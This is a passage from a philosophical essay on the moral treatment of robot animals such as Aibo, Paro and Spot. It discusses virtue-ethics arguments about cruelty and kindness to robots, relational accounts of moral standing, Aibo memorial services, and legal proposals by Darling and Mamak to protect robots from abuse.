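A critic can object that if the beating only reveals the man's cruelty, it is no more to blame than a thermometer that shows a fever. He was just as cruel the day before, and would have been just as cruel if he had left the robot alone and watched television. So the fact that the beating reveals a vice seems to give him no reason to stop, except perhaps to protect his reputation, which is not at risk here because nobody is watching.

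This is a good objection to Cappuccio and colleagues' claim that robot abuse is blameworthy primarily because it reveals a defect. It works less well against the idea that the man is exercising his cruelty. Someone who spends an evening gloating over a rival's illness harms nobody, but he is being spiteful, not just showing that he has a spiteful character, and he could have turned his mind to something else. Similarly, a man who repeatedly hits a robot for the pleasure of hearing it yelp is indulging his cruelty and could stop.

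Whether that makes the beating wrong depends on a larger dispute in virtue ethics. According to agent-based theories, the moral quality of an act depends entirely on the motives and character behind it. If so, an act done out of cruelty is wrong even if it has no victim. But people often seem to act rightly from bad motives. Few people would say, for example, that a prosecutor who convicts a guilty man out of spite should have let him go. *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for Its Own Sake* likewise holds that someone can count as cruel whether or not what he did was wrong.

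The more cautious conclusion is that the man deserves criticism for enjoying the robot's apparent pain, but that hitting it is not wrong in itself. This still gives him a reason not to beat the robot for fun, since the enjoyment is what deserves criticism, but it gives the engineer no reason to stop testing Spot.

### Why Sparrow won't praise kindness to robots

Sparrow thinks people can show vices in how they treat robots but not virtues, though it would seem that if they can show one, they can show the other. He imagines an owner who remembers to pat her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and always speaks to it gently, and he has no inclination to admire her for it. Cappuccio and colleagues, by contrast, think relationships with robots give people a chance to develop virtues as well as vices.

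Part of Sparrow's explanation is that people are right to be more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. As Aristotle observed, there are more ways to be bad than good, and overlooking a vice usually does more damage than overlooking a virtue. People therefore judge failed attempts to harm differently from failed attempts to help. An incompetent poisoner who puts sugar in his victim's tea by mistake is nearly as bad as a murderer. But someone who tries to help and is hopelessly incompetent gets much less credit than someone who succeeds, and people may doubt how much he wanted to help. Robots can't be hurt or helped, so both cruelty and kindness to them fail, but Sparrow thinks the failure mainly reduces the credit people get for kindness.

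The comparison with failed attempts is flawed because the poisoner thinks he is killing someone, whereas the man with the robot dog knows he is hurting nothing. He is more like someone who stirs sugar into his own tea and imagines it is poison. That might be an unpleasant thing to enjoy, but it is not attempted murder. Sparrow's case therefore has to rest on what the man enjoys, not on any attempt to cause pain.

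Sparrow's other reason is that kindness requires practical wisdom. Kindness aims at the good of people or other feeling creatures, so a kind person has to know roughly who can benefit from it. An owner who treats her robot dog as though it could benefit overlooks this. Vice doesn't require such wisdom, so a man can be cruel while completely mistaken about what he is doing. Sparrow allows two exceptions. Someone who winces when she sees a robot dog kicked may be responding out of concern for real dogs, and someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog may be truly kind to it. He went a little further in an earlier talk, *Virtues and vices in our relationships with robots*, saying that acting out good behaviour with robots may sometimes be morally problematic.

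If Sparrow is right, his argument gives owners a reason not to be cruel to their robots but no reason to be kind to them. On his view, someone who leaves a Moflin in a drawer for a year shows no vice, and Wang Yimeng shows no virtue by carrying her Ropet to work.

### Coeckelbergh's reply

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) objects to both of Sparrow's reasons. He says that even if people are quicker to condemn vice than to praise virtue, perhaps they shouldn't be, and that they might do more good by praising kindness wherever they find it, including kindness to robots. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's point that overlooking vice does more harm than overlooking virtue.

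Coeckelbergh also thinks that vice requires knowledge. Someone who does wrong deliberately has to know what he is doing and how to do it, and if he doesn't, he may not be vicious. The bully does know that he is kicking Spot and what will happen when he does. But Sparrow can accept this, because his claim is that the bully, unlike a kind person, doesn't need to understand what is good for anyone.

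Coeckelbergh's best-known comparison is with flight simulators, in which pilots acquire real skills without leaving the ground. If virtue resembles a skill, as many virtue ethicists believe, an owner might learn real kindness by practising on a robot. She could do this deliberately, without any delusions about the robot, in order to be kinder to people later.

This may well be right, but it concerns the effects of treating robots kindly, and Sparrow accepts that people might become kind by practising on robots. He denies only that the practice is already kindness, just as a pilot learning to fly in a simulator isn't yet flying. The two philosophers also disagree less than it seems about what gentleness reveals, because Sparrow concedes that being gentle with a robot is "some evidence of a kind disposition". The asymmetry is therefore only that people can exercise cruelty on a robot but not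 kindness, even if their gentleness shows that they are kind and helps to keep them so.

Coeckelbergh also asks how much a kind person has to get right. Many pet owners have some false belief about their animals, and it would be absurd to say that none of them is kind. Sparrow would probably have to say that only certain mistakes matter, such as thinking that something can benefit when it can't. Most owners of robot pets don't make that mistake. Someone who strokes a Paro because it calms her, knowing that it feels nothing, is not deluded and is not doing it for Paro's sake.

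Finally, Coeckelbergh objects that Sparrow's argument still relies on the robot's properties. Virtue ethics appealed to people partly because it let them criticise robot abuse without deciding what robots are. Yet Sparrow denies that kindness to a robot is real kindness precisely because robots cannot feel. This is a problem for anyone who wanted to avoid that question, but not much of one for Sparrow, who can agree with the properties view that nobody can wrong a robot and still criticise the person who abuses one.

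### Testing the asymmetry

Sparrow wrote that audiences at his talks seemed to share his intuitions, but he had not tested this. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues tested it in an online experiment, published in February 2026 as *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They analysed responses from 146 of the 165 American adults who responded.

The researchers prepared 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, four at each of ten levels from very wrong to very good. Each participant read the four stories from one level. They first rated the main character's courage, temperance, prudence and justice by responding to 24 statements on a scale of 1 to 10. Then they answered three questions about how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was.

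Wang and colleagues plotted ratings of character against ratings of behaviour. If people judged as Sparrow does, the curve should have risen steeply as behaviour went from cruel to neutral, then flattened from neutral to kind. Of the curves they tried, a cubic curve fitted best. It accounted for about 50 to 55 percent of the variation in the four virtue ratings, compared with 43 to 49 percent for a straight line. Wang and colleagues concluded that the relationship was symmetrical, and that people praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty.

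The cubic fit by itself is weak evidence for this. Every cubic curve is symmetrical, in that it looks the same after half a turn about its centre, but that centre need not fall where behaviour is neutral. The researchers also list the quadratic curve (the same formula without *x*³) as symmetrical, although a quadratic can flatten just as Sparrow's view predicts.

Their other figures are more convincing. If praise had levelled off, a quadratic curve would have fitted noticeably better than a straight line, but it improved the fit by no more than half a percentage point. Averaged across all four virtues, the characters scored about 3.1 in the worst stories and 7.9 in the best, which are almost equally far from 5.5, the middle of the scale.

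A bigger problem is that many of the stories have little to do with cruelty or kindness to robots. One of the worst characters is a doctor who treats patients as disposable in experiments that transfer their minds into robots. Among the best is a customer who insists on paying when a faulty robot cashier offers him money. Another praiseworthy character spends decades finding ways to make robots last longer and gives the results away, which benefits everyone who owns one. The character most like Sparrow's gentle owner is a woman who shares her umbrella with a robot that must not get wet. None of the stories involves a robot animal.

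The measures were not ideal either. Statements such as "Sam sets challenging goals and objectives" have little to do with whether Sam is kind. Answers to the three questions about behaviour were also inconsistent with one another. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.288, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7.

A better survey could show whether most people share Sparrow's intuitions, but not whether they should. Sparrow says explicitly that his pattern of praise and blame is "how things should be". If everyone admired the owner who takes her robot dog for walks, he could reply that they were too easily impressed. People might also rate her highly because they guess that she is kind to everyone. Sparrow could accept that guess, since he agrees that her gentleness is some evidence of kindness. To find out whether people share his view, researchers would have to ask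 them whether patting the robot was itself a kind act.

### What the man enjoyed

On Sparrow's view, the man's motive for beating the robot dog matters most, and it makes no difference that he owns the robot, that nobody sees him, or that he will be just as gentle as before with his sister's dog. The case leaves his motive open.

If the man is amused by the yelps and hits the robot again to hear more, he is indulging a taste for something that looks like suffering. Sparrow would call that cruel. The criticism is strongest if he would still enjoy it when he thought the robot could feel, and weaker if that thought would appal him. If he is in a rage and takes no pleasure in the yelps, he has shown a bad temper, much as he would by kicking a door. If he is bored and wants to see what the machine does, he may have shown nothing worse than curiosity.

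One evening is also weak evidence of what a man is like. He may have acted out of character, and even he may not know how much to read into it. If he looks forward to doing it again, he has better reason to worry about himself.

Cappuccio and colleagues would also consider how the man related to his robot in the years before the beating. They excused the worker who kicks prototypes partly because the worker had no relationship with the prototypes, whereas the man may have been fond of his robot.

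## Owners' attachment and moral standing based on relationships

Some owners are so fond of their robot dogs that they send ones that can't be repaired to a Buddhist temple for a memorial service. The custom grew out of a shortage of spare parts. After Sony stopped servicing the first Aibos, former Sony employee Nobuyuki Norimatsu set up a repair company, A-Fun, which took parts from other Aibos. Its staff call these robots organ donors. Some owners found it hard to give up a robot for this, so A-Fun asked Bungen Oi, the priest of a 450-year-old temple east of Tokyo, to hold a memorial service before it removed the parts.

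Oi held the first service in January 2015 for 17 Aibos, according to *Japan's Robots*. White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* describes a service for 109 in the spring of 2018. The robots sat in rows on an altar covered in white linen while Oi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, and a small humanoid robot recited the closing sutra. About fifty people came, though A-Fun's employees outnumbered the owners. Afterwards the employees packed the robots into boxes and took them away for parts. The Jakarta Post's *Fido funeral* (2018) quotes a letter from one owner: "Tears rose in my eyes when I decided to say goodbye."

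The services for Aibos show that some owners grieve, but they are weaker evidence that owners think of the robots as living animals. Japanese temples have held similar rites for dolls and, since at least the seventeenth century, for worn-out sewing needles. One purpose of these rites is to let people dispose of an object without lingering attachment.

Owners who have to part with an Aibo can donate it to Sony's adoption programme, which repairs it and passes it on to a hospital or care home. Sony first wipes the previous owner's data, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sony starts ‘foster parent’ program for Aibo*. SlashGear's *Sony Creates An Aibo 'Foster Program'* reports that if an Aibo is beyond repair, Sony uses its working parts to mend others. The Sony official in charge told ABC News that owners feel they are sending off "what has become to them like their own child". Sony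 has an interest in saying so, but the letters to the temple suggest it is true of some owners.

### Hurting the owner and wronging the robot

Suppose a vandal breaks into the temple the night before a service and stamps on one of the Aibos. Its owner is heartbroken. The simplest explanation of what the vandal did wrong is that he hurt her, and that her feelings gave him a reason to leave the robot alone. Even someone who thinks robots have no moral status can accept this explanation.

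A bolder explanation is that ten years in its owner's home had given the Aibo moral standing of its own, so the vandal wronged the robot as well as the owner.

These explanations lead to different conclusions if the owner no longer cares. Perhaps she lost interest in the Aibo years ago and sent it to the temple only because A-Fun suggested it. In that case the vandal has hurt nobody's feelings, although he has still broken into a temple and destroyed parts that A-Fun wanted. If the bolder explanation is right, he may also have wronged the Aibo, because it spent years as part of a household.

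### Coeckelbergh's four conditions

In 2021 Coeckelbergh worked out a general account of when people should protect a robot for the sake of the humans involved. He treats robots as Kant treated the dog, assuming that they have no moral standing of their own, or at least that nobody knows of any. He then argues that people should still give a robot some indirect moral standing if it meets any one of these conditions:

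1. Other people would see someone who treated the robot badly as a bad person, or as a danger to humans.
2. Someone has a relationship with the robot and has become attached to it, even if the robot feels nothing in return.
3. The robot is a partner in a game or a job, and it is desirable or necessary that this joint activity continues.
4. The person dealing with the robot seriously doubts whether it has moral standing.

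Each condition is sufficient for indirect standing, and none is necessary. Coeckelbergh thinks that the more fully a robot meets them, the more indirect standing it has, but probably always less standing than something that matters in its own right.

The first condition adds other people's judgement to the arguments about character from Kant and Sparrow. It probably counts against the man who beat his robot dog. Nobody saw him, but the condition concerns how people *would* see him, and many of the viewers in Yang and colleagues' study would have thought badly of him. The condition does not apply when people who understood the situation would see nothing wrong, as when an engineer kicks Spot to test its balance.

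However, other people can be mistaken. If everyone in a village thought it wicked to leave a robot dog outside a church, their opinion alone would give a visitor who did so very little reason to think he was wicked. The condition is more plausible if it requires that other people would be *right* to think badly of the person. But then the arguments about character have to show that they would be right, and public opinion adds little.

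Coeckelbergh illustrates the second condition with a care robot that comforts a patient. Respect for the patient's feelings might lead someone else not to hit the robot. This reason no longer applies if the patient stops caring about the robot or is happy to see it go.

Mistreating a robot may wrong its owner even if she never finds out. Suppose a night porter uses a patient's Paro, a robot seal, as a football and puts it back unmarked. Most people would probably say that he has treated her badly, much as if he had read her diary. If so, her attachment gives others a reason to treat the robot well out of respect for what she cares about, as well as to spare her distress.

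Attachment gives a robot much less protection from the person who is attached to it. If the man who beat his robot dog was still fond of it, his act may have been sad or foolish, but the feelings he disregarded were his own, so he has little ground for complaint. If he had stopped caring about it, the second condition doesn't apply to him.

The Aibo that coaxes children into examinations in Kawasaki meets the third condition, because breaking it would make the doctors' work harder and the children more frightened. It would no longer meet the condition if the clinic stopped needing it or another Aibo could do the job just as well. Coeckelbergh compares this case with harming a blind person's dog, which would be wrong partly because the person needs it. But breaking a blind person's white cane would be wrong for the same reason. He accepts that his arguments also apply to teddy bears, and thinks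 that interactive robots meet the conditions more fully. This is doubtful for the third condition, since many people need their cane more than anyone needs an Aibo.

The fourth condition calls for caution when in doubt, but it depends on whether the person dealing with the robot has doubts. Coeckelbergh proposes that one user's doubt is enough to give a robot some standing, though others may question it, and that widespread agreement would justify giving it more. The condition no longer applies when the user is sure, as the man with the robot dog is. Oddly, this means that someone who never thinks about the matter has less reason to be careful than someone who does. Coeckelbergh could avoid this by counting only reasonable doubt, but whether doubt is reasonable depends on the evidence about the robot.

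Coeckelbergh sees indirect standing as a safeguard for when people fail to recognise that someone matters, not as a replacement for direct standing. He applies it to humans too. He imagines a woman who has learned from propaganda that a certain group of people is less than human. When she meets a member of that group, she begins to doubt this. Even if she isn't ready to accept him as her equal, her doubt already gives her a reason to treat him well.

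This is a good reason to take such doubts seriously. But the example is persuasive partly because the man in front of her really is a person, and she is starting to notice it. As far as anyone can tell, an owner who begins to have doubts about a Moflin is not noticing anything like that.

### Relationships before properties

The four conditions leave open whether a robot could have moral standing of its own. Coeckelbergh has also worked with Gunkel to develop the more radical relational view, which rejects how the properties view answers that question.

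Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, see two problems with basing moral standing on a being's properties. Philosophers have never agreed on which property counts, and nobody can look inside another being to check for it.

According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, people regularly decide who matters first and afterwards "find" the properties that justify the decision. A family with a new puppy names it, talks to it and lets it sleep on the sofa without first studying its nervous system, and if anyone asks, they are sure that it has feelings. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh conclude that moral standing arises from the place a being has in people's lives. On this view, calling an Aibo "just a machine" doesn't settle how to treat it, because talking about it that way helps to make it a mere thing.

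Gunkel reached this view through Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who held that meeting another person face to face puts us under an obligation before we know what that person is. Levinas was thinking of humans, but Gunkel asks whether meeting an animal or a machine can do the same. In *Robot rights* he argues that people dealing with a human, an animal or a robot cannot avoid deciding whether it is someone who deserves moral concern or something that does not.

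Coeckelbergh puts more weight on language and culture. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he asks what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral standing at all. Part of his answer is that the words people use have already shaped how a thing appears to them. A-Fun's employees, for example, talk about "surgery" instead of repairs.

The temple services fit this view well. Norimatsu said that he wanted to return the robots' souls to their owners and "make the robot a machine", and that A-Fun takes no parts until after the funeral. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could say that the Aibo becomes a mere source of parts only once the service has ended its place in a family. But the service may only make parting easier for the owner, which would explain equally well why A-Fun waits.

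Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, also bases robots' moral standing on relationships. She thinks people should appreciate social robots for their part in close relationships and not value them only as tools. Her view is attractive because appreciation does not depend on what the robot feels. But a violinist can appreciate an old violin and be ashamed of leaving it out in the rain without having wronged it. Showing that people should appreciate robots therefore does not by itself show that people can wrong them.

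### The argument from hidden inner lives

Nobody can observe another being's feelings directly, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say, but people can still have good evidence about them, as Smids argued against Danaher. The lack of direct observation therefore doesn't make feelings irrelevant to how people should treat that being. In *Is it time for robot rights?* (2021), Müller accepts that uncertainty about the moral status of others raises real problems, but he finds the proposals for a relational turn "ultimately unmotivated".

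The fact that people often respond to something before they know what it is doesn't settle the matter either. A driver who sees a dark shape in the road is right to brake before he knows what it is, but if it turns out to be a bin bag, he can drive over it. Nyholm makes a similar point in a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote. He thinks Gunkel is probably right that people do not usually identify a being's properties before working out how to treat it, but he denies that this makes mental properties unimportant to how people *should* treat it.

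Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are aware of the gap between what people do and what they ought to do. They say that most ethical theories derive an "ought" from an "is", and that their own approach does the reverse. But their account often seems to start from how people already treat something, which is also a fact about what people do. Many people name their Roombas and eat pigs, but that doesn't settle whether they should do either.

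Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's best reply is Levinas's idea that an encounter obliges people to respond before they know anything about what they have met, so the "ought" is there from the start. Even if this is true, it doesn't determine which response is right. The man who hit the robot dog did respond to it. To say that he responded wrongly, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need to explain how he should have responded, which is hard to do without asking what could be good or bad for the robot.

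### Relativism and the stray dog

Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio worry that the relational view leads to relativism. If moral standing depends on relationships, the same model of Aibo might have a moral claim in one country and none in another. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that different cultures can apply shared norms in different ways without everything being permitted. They add that the moral status a community gives something is a social fact, which no individual can change just by thinking otherwise.

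This reply also solves a puzzle about mistreatment. If a robot's standing depended only on how its owner treated it, beating the robot would show that it had very little standing, and nobody could treat a robot worse than it deserved. If standing depends on social practice instead, other people can judge the owner by that practice. But practice around robot dogs is hardly settled yet. Some owners hold funerals for them while others leave them in drawers, so it is unclear what the relational view implies about the man who beat his.

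Settled practices can also be wrong. For centuries English crowds watched dogs attack chained bears, and the bears' low standing was as firmly established as any social fact. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise exclusions like this, and they say their approach helps by showing that people with power decided who counted. That may well make people suspicious of the decision. But to show that the decision was wrong, a critic has to point to something it ignored, most obviously the bears' pain.

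A related worry is that if relationships create moral standing, an Aibo that a family has adored for ten years seems to have more of it than a stray dog that has never had an owner. This would be a terrible result, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't accept it. They say that a being can make a demand on anyone who meets it, whether or not anybody is fond of it, and they condemn industrial farming for turning animals into raw material.

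Coeckelbergh also suggests that it may be enough for moral standing if people could imagine having a relationship with a being and feeling for it. This would protect the stray dog, but it would also protect a Moflin that had always been kept in a drawer, and perhaps a stapler. He could exclude the stapler by saying that a relationship with a stray would be good for the stray, but then he would be relying on what the dog can feel. Palmer avoids this difficulty by starting from sentience, so for her a stray that nobody knows still has some claim on everyone.

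### Sætra's objections

In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, Sætra (2021) argues that the relational view is less of a break with older views than its defenders suppose. Gunkel criticised Darling for making robots' protection depend on how humans see them. Sætra replies that the relational view does the same, since the relationship is one-sided and nothing that happens inside the robot makes a difference. He thinks relationalists should admit that they put humans at the centre, though he doesn't think doing so is always bad.

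He also argues that the relational view amounts to a properties view, because a thing's properties determine how people relate to it. He imagines becoming attached to a particular Paro. If only actual relationships count, he has responsibilities to that seal but none to the identical one next to it. If a possible relationship is enough, every Paro has moral standing, but only because they all have features that people respond to, so standing still depends on properties.

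Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never wanted to discard properties. They think what matters is how properties appear to people within a relationship. They also argue that the properties view is itself an unacknowledged form of relationalism, because people attribute feelings to beings they have already decided to care about.

The first part of this reply is fair, and it probably answers the charge of inconsistency. But relying on appearances makes Sætra's remaining objection harder to answer. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball, and small children feel similarly about their blankets. Sætra asks whether these things have moral standing too, and who decides. If they do, almost anything could, and if they don't, defenders of the relational view need a way to tell a real relationship from an imagined one.

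Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could accept that the volleyball has some standing on the island. But it seems simpler to say that the volleyball matters *to the castaway*, and that anyone who met him would have a reason not to puncture it. Coeckelbergh's second condition supports this reason without giving the ball standing of its own.

Sony's adoption programme raises a similar problem. An Aibo arrives at a hospital with the same body but without the data from its years with its owner. If the relationship gave the Aibo its standing, it is unclear whether the robot that had this standing is now at the hospital or Sony erased that robot along with the data. If only the owner's feelings matter, this problem does not arise. Sony should tell the owner what it plans to do and respect her wishes as far as it can.

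### Sparrow's charge of self-deception

An owner's attachment might itself be a mistake. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argued this long before he wrote about cruelty to robots. He was responding to people who hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely old people. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A robot pet only appears to have feelings.
2. Someone who loves it as people love real pets must believe, at some level, that it loves them back.
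3. So this love depends on self-deception.
4. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately.
5. So they should not indulge in such love, and companies should not encourage it.

Sparrow knows that most owners would say their pet is only a robot. He infers that if they still love it like a dog, they must have unconscious mistaken beliefs. He considers their love and grief sentimental, and thinks a robot deserves only the feelings that might suit a car or a wristwatch.

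The duty in the fourth step is weak. Sparrow allows that some self-deception is good for people, and thinks the duty applies when a delusion leads someone to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship. Even then, he thinks the owner is more foolish than immoral. He more strongly criticizes companies that intend their customers to be deluded, or can foresee that they will be. The argument would not apply to a robot with a real personality, since there would be nothing wrong with befriending it.

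To show that happiness is not enough, Sparrow describes a machine that gives an old woman in a drab nursing home the illusion of going to dances and on skiing trips. Few people would think this an acceptable response to her loneliness, however much she enjoyed it. The comparison works fairly well for a patient who thinks Paro is a live seal, but less well for Wang Yimeng, who knows her Ropet is a robot.

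### Rodogno's reply from fiction

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, attacks the second step. He compares love of a robot pet with feelings about fictional characters. A reader may cry when Anna Karenina dies, though he knows that she never existed. Philosophers call this the paradox of fiction, because people seem unable to pity someone they don't believe exists. If philosophers can explain the reader's tears without attributing a false belief to him, the same explanation may show how an owner can love her Aibo without secretly believing that it loves her.

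White and Katsuno's interviews give this reply some support. They found that Oi and other enthusiasts enjoyed the tension between seeing a robot as artificial and seeing it as alive, and felt no need to resolve it. Matsunaga, a technology consultant, told them he thinks the things he owns have a spirit "because I want to think so". His remark could also help Sparrow, because it reveals a motive for the belief. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), self-deceivers seem to acquire and keep a false belief because of some motive or emotion, despite the evidence. But people who deceive themselves don't usually announce their motive, so Matsunaga sounds more like someone playing a game he enjoys.

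Oi is a different case, because he told reporters that "all things have a bit of soul". He may mean this literally, in which case Sparrow is objecting to a religious view about everything, including mountains and rivers, rather than to a delusion about robots in particular.

The comparison with fiction has limits. A robot pet greets its owner every evening for years, long after a novel would have ended. More importantly, people can enjoy a story as fiction only if they know it is fiction, and many young children and some people with dementia don't know that a robot's affection is simulated. Sparrow's objection is strongest for them, but it is hard to blame them for deceiving themselves, and most of the responsibility would lie with whoever gave them the robot.

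Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) judge the illusion that a robot is sentient by the harm it can do, rather than by a duty to see the world accurately. They worry that it can lead people to trust robots too much and to use them for the care and companionship of vulnerable people. This seems a better test than Sparrow's. Under it, a nurse could leave a Paro with a patient who thinks it is alive, if it calms him and people still visit him. Using the Paro to replace those visits would be harder to justify.

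Some philosophers doubt that a robot's wagging tail deceives anyone. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher distinguishes between false signals about a robot's own feelings, false claims about the outside world, and concealment of the robot's abilities. He thinks the first is not best understood as deception. A robot dog that secretly filmed its owner would be an example of the third, and she would have much stronger grounds to complain about the filming than about the wagging tail.

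If loving a robot is like loving a fictional character, the owner need not be deluded, but the robot gains no moral standing from it, just as readers of *Anna Karenina* owe Anna nothing. Sweeney draws this conclusion in *Social Robots*, which describes attachment to robots as life-enhancing but denies that it gives anyone a moral reason to consider the fictional character.

Even if Sparrow is right, other people should still respect an owner's feelings. The woman whose Aibo lay on the altar may have deceived herself for ten years, but her grief was real, and the vandal was wrong to cause it.

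Rodogno goes further in defending owners, arguing that even if their love is sentimental, this does not make it bad or vicious. He still worries that if robot companions became widespread, people might lose valuable ways of living that help make them who they are. Keeping an animal could be one of them. Sparrow points out that much of what makes a dog inconvenient also makes it worth having, since its owner arranges her day around an animal that needs her. A woman whose landlord forbids dogs loses nothing by buying a Ropet. But if people routinely responded to such rules by getting robots, landlords and care homes would have less reason to change them, and fewer people would ever live with an animal.

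## Protecting robot animals by law or making them look less alive

Property law doesn't stop a man from beating his own robot dog. If a neighbour smashed it, the man could demand compensation, but owners are generally free to wreck what they own. Animals are an exception. A dog is also property, but in many countries it is a crime for its owner to beat it. If it matters morally how people treat robot animals, the law could make a similar exception for them. Robots, unlike dogs, could also be designed to look less alive.

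### Darling's proposal

Darling suggested in 2012 that societies might extend limited legal protection to social robots, modeled on animal abuse laws. Such a law would restrict what people do with their own robots, just as existing laws stop farmers from mistreating their own chickens. She says legislators should start thinking about such a law, but not that they should pass one now.

Darling gives two reasons why the law might protect robot animals. The first is that people may demand it. She thinks animal laws already follow popular feeling more than biology. Many Americans object to eating horses but not cows, and few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale song. People who become attached to robots may want to protect them as well. This could well be right as a prediction, but it is a poor justification. Horses and cows can both suffer, so a law that protects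 only horses at least protects animals that need it. Darling recognises that many people would object to basing laws on sentiment.

Her other reason is that a law could discourage behaviour that might spread. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet partly because it was expensive, but also because the toddler might go on to kick a real cat. They can't stop other people's children in the same way. Darling imagines a child at a playground who sees older children "torture" the kind of robot she loves at home. That child's distress is a reason to stop them, whether or not cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people or animals. The rest of this reason depends on it doing so, and there is little evidence that it does, especially in adults.

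Darling admits that the law would be hard to write. She suggests defining a social robot as "an embodied object with a certain degree of autonomous behavior" designed specifically to interact socially with humans. This definition would exclude the mine-clearing robot that the colonel felt sorry for, because it wasn't designed to be social, but the definition might still cover too much. Legislators would also have to weigh the cost of enforcement and the possible damage to research and investment.

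Defining mistreatment may be even harder. Darling thinks that animal abuse laws would settle many cases, but those laws can rely on what animals need. Starving a dog is abuse because the dog needs food. A Moflin left in a drawer for a year needs nothing, so legislators could call this neglect only if they decided that the treatment looks bad or is bad for the owner.

### Mamak's ban on public violence

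In *Should violence against robots be banned?* (2022), the legal scholar Kamil Mamak proposes banning violence against robots in public but not in private. People could defend a general ban by appealing to robots' own properties, Kant's argument, virtue ethics or the relational view, but Mamak argues that none of these has enough agreement behind it to be likely to persuade legislators. A ban on public violence avoids the dispute because its purpose is to protect the people who would otherwise have to watch.

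In *Mistreatment of Robots*, Mamak compares violence against robots with public offences in Poland. An indecent act in public can lead to a fine of up to 1,500 zlotys, and drinking alcohol is illegal in most public places, but anyone may drink or walk around naked at home. Mamak writes that such acts are "not bad per se" but undesirable in some social settings. He thinks violence against robots belongs in the same category because many people find it unpleasant to watch, even when they know the robot feels nothing. He also cites a survey in which internet users mostly opposed rights for robots but supported protecting them from cruelty.

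Mamak's draft law reads, "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." The punishment would be a reprimand or a fine, with no criminal record. The law would cover only deliberate violence and would exempt artistic performances. He prefers "life-like" to Darling's "social" because anyone can see whether a robot looks alive, whereas it may be impossible to tell in advance what a robot is for. A robot that looked like a loaf of bread would get no protection, however sophisticated it was.

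This is a more workable test than Darling's, but it may exclude one of Mamak's own examples. In California in 2019, a drunk person knocked over a security robot called K5 and repeatedly kicked it. *Wired* covered the case under the headline "Of Course Citizens Should Be Allowed to Kick Robots", and Mamak says he is defending the opposite view. But K5 rolls on wheels and is shaped roughly like a giant egg, so it is doubtful whether his law would cover it.

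The table shows which acts each law would prohibit, assuming that the robot dog counts as both social and life-like.

| Act | Property law | Darling's proposal | Mamak's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing a neighbour's robot dog in the street | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kicking a neighbour's robot dog in the street without damaging it | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Beating one's own robot dog in a park | No | Yes | Yes |
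| Beating one's own robot dog at home | No | Yes | No |

Mamak's law would not apply to the man who beats his robot dog at home, since nobody else has to see it. It would also do little to prevent carry-over, because someone who hits a robot every week probably does it mostly at home. Anyone worried about the habit would need a law more like Darling's, but that would be very hard to enforce. A vet may notice and report a dog's injuries, but hardly anyone would notice or report dents in a robot.

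The bigger problem with Mamak's argument is that other people's discomfort is a weak reason to prohibit something. In many places, the sight of two men holding hands has disgusted onlookers, but that was no good reason to fine the men. Mamak could reply that he is arguing only for consistency, and that anyone who accepts laws against public nudity should accept his too. But a critic could just as consistently conclude that some existing laws go too far. Mamak concedes that spitting and screaming in public also bother people and are mostly legal. Part of his answer is that violence against robots is a new problem that society has not yet decided how to deal with.

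He also expects that a ban might gradually lead people to believe that robots matter in their own right, because laws can change moral opinion. He calls this a possible "side effect" and acknowledges that some people would see it as an argument against the ban. Anyone who holds the properties view has good reason to agree with them, since the law would encourage a false belief.

### Whether such laws would ban too much

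Flattery acknowledges that a law based on the indirect argument might set a bad precedent, since the same reasoning could justify banning police work or a third glass of wine. He replies that his argument is mainly about robots that look and act very much like humans or animals, so it would not justify banning all robots, "let alone pilsners and police officers". He adds that the same problem affects Kant's argument about animals and many other moral principles. He leaves open how much of morality the law should enforce.

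The first reply limits which robots the law would cover, but it doesn't explain why legislators should act against beating robots and not against drinking wine, which has a much better established link to violence. To do so, Flattery would need to say how large the effect is, how much people would lose from a ban, and whether something milder would work. Alcohol laws already draw such distinctions, forbidding drunk driving, which is very dangerous and easy to avoid, but allowing wine with dinner.

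By these standards, the case for a law against beating robots is mixed. Hardly anyone would lose much by having to stop. But nobody has shown that beating robots makes people more violent, and enforcing the law at home would mean investigating what people do to their own belongings. Such a law would be easier to justify if there were no milder way to reduce that risk.

### Changing the robot instead

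Johnson and Verdicchio, in a passage quoted in *Are robots like animals?*, say that if cruelty to humanoid robots did make people crueller to one another, society could restrict either what people do to the robots or how companies design them. Designers could, for example, make robots look less human or leave out any signs of suffering. But changing how a dog looks would not stop it from suffering.

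The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an international statement of principles, says that the development of AI systems "should not encourage cruel behavior toward robots designed to resemble human beings", and applies the same rule to robots that resemble animals in appearance or behaviour. The rule appears under solidarity, among principles about preserving bonds between people, which suggests that its purpose is to protect people rather than robots. It is an ethical principle for developers, not a law. It doesn't forbid anyone to hit a robot, but a company would clearly be going against it by selling a robot puppy designed to make hitting it fun.

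Flattery goes further and argues that designers should avoid making robots seem sentient in the first place. He gets there from the indirect argument, roughly as follows:

1. The indirect argument recommends protecting robots only in order to protect people.
2. If the argument is sound, robots that seem to feel are a danger to people, and people created this danger by making them.
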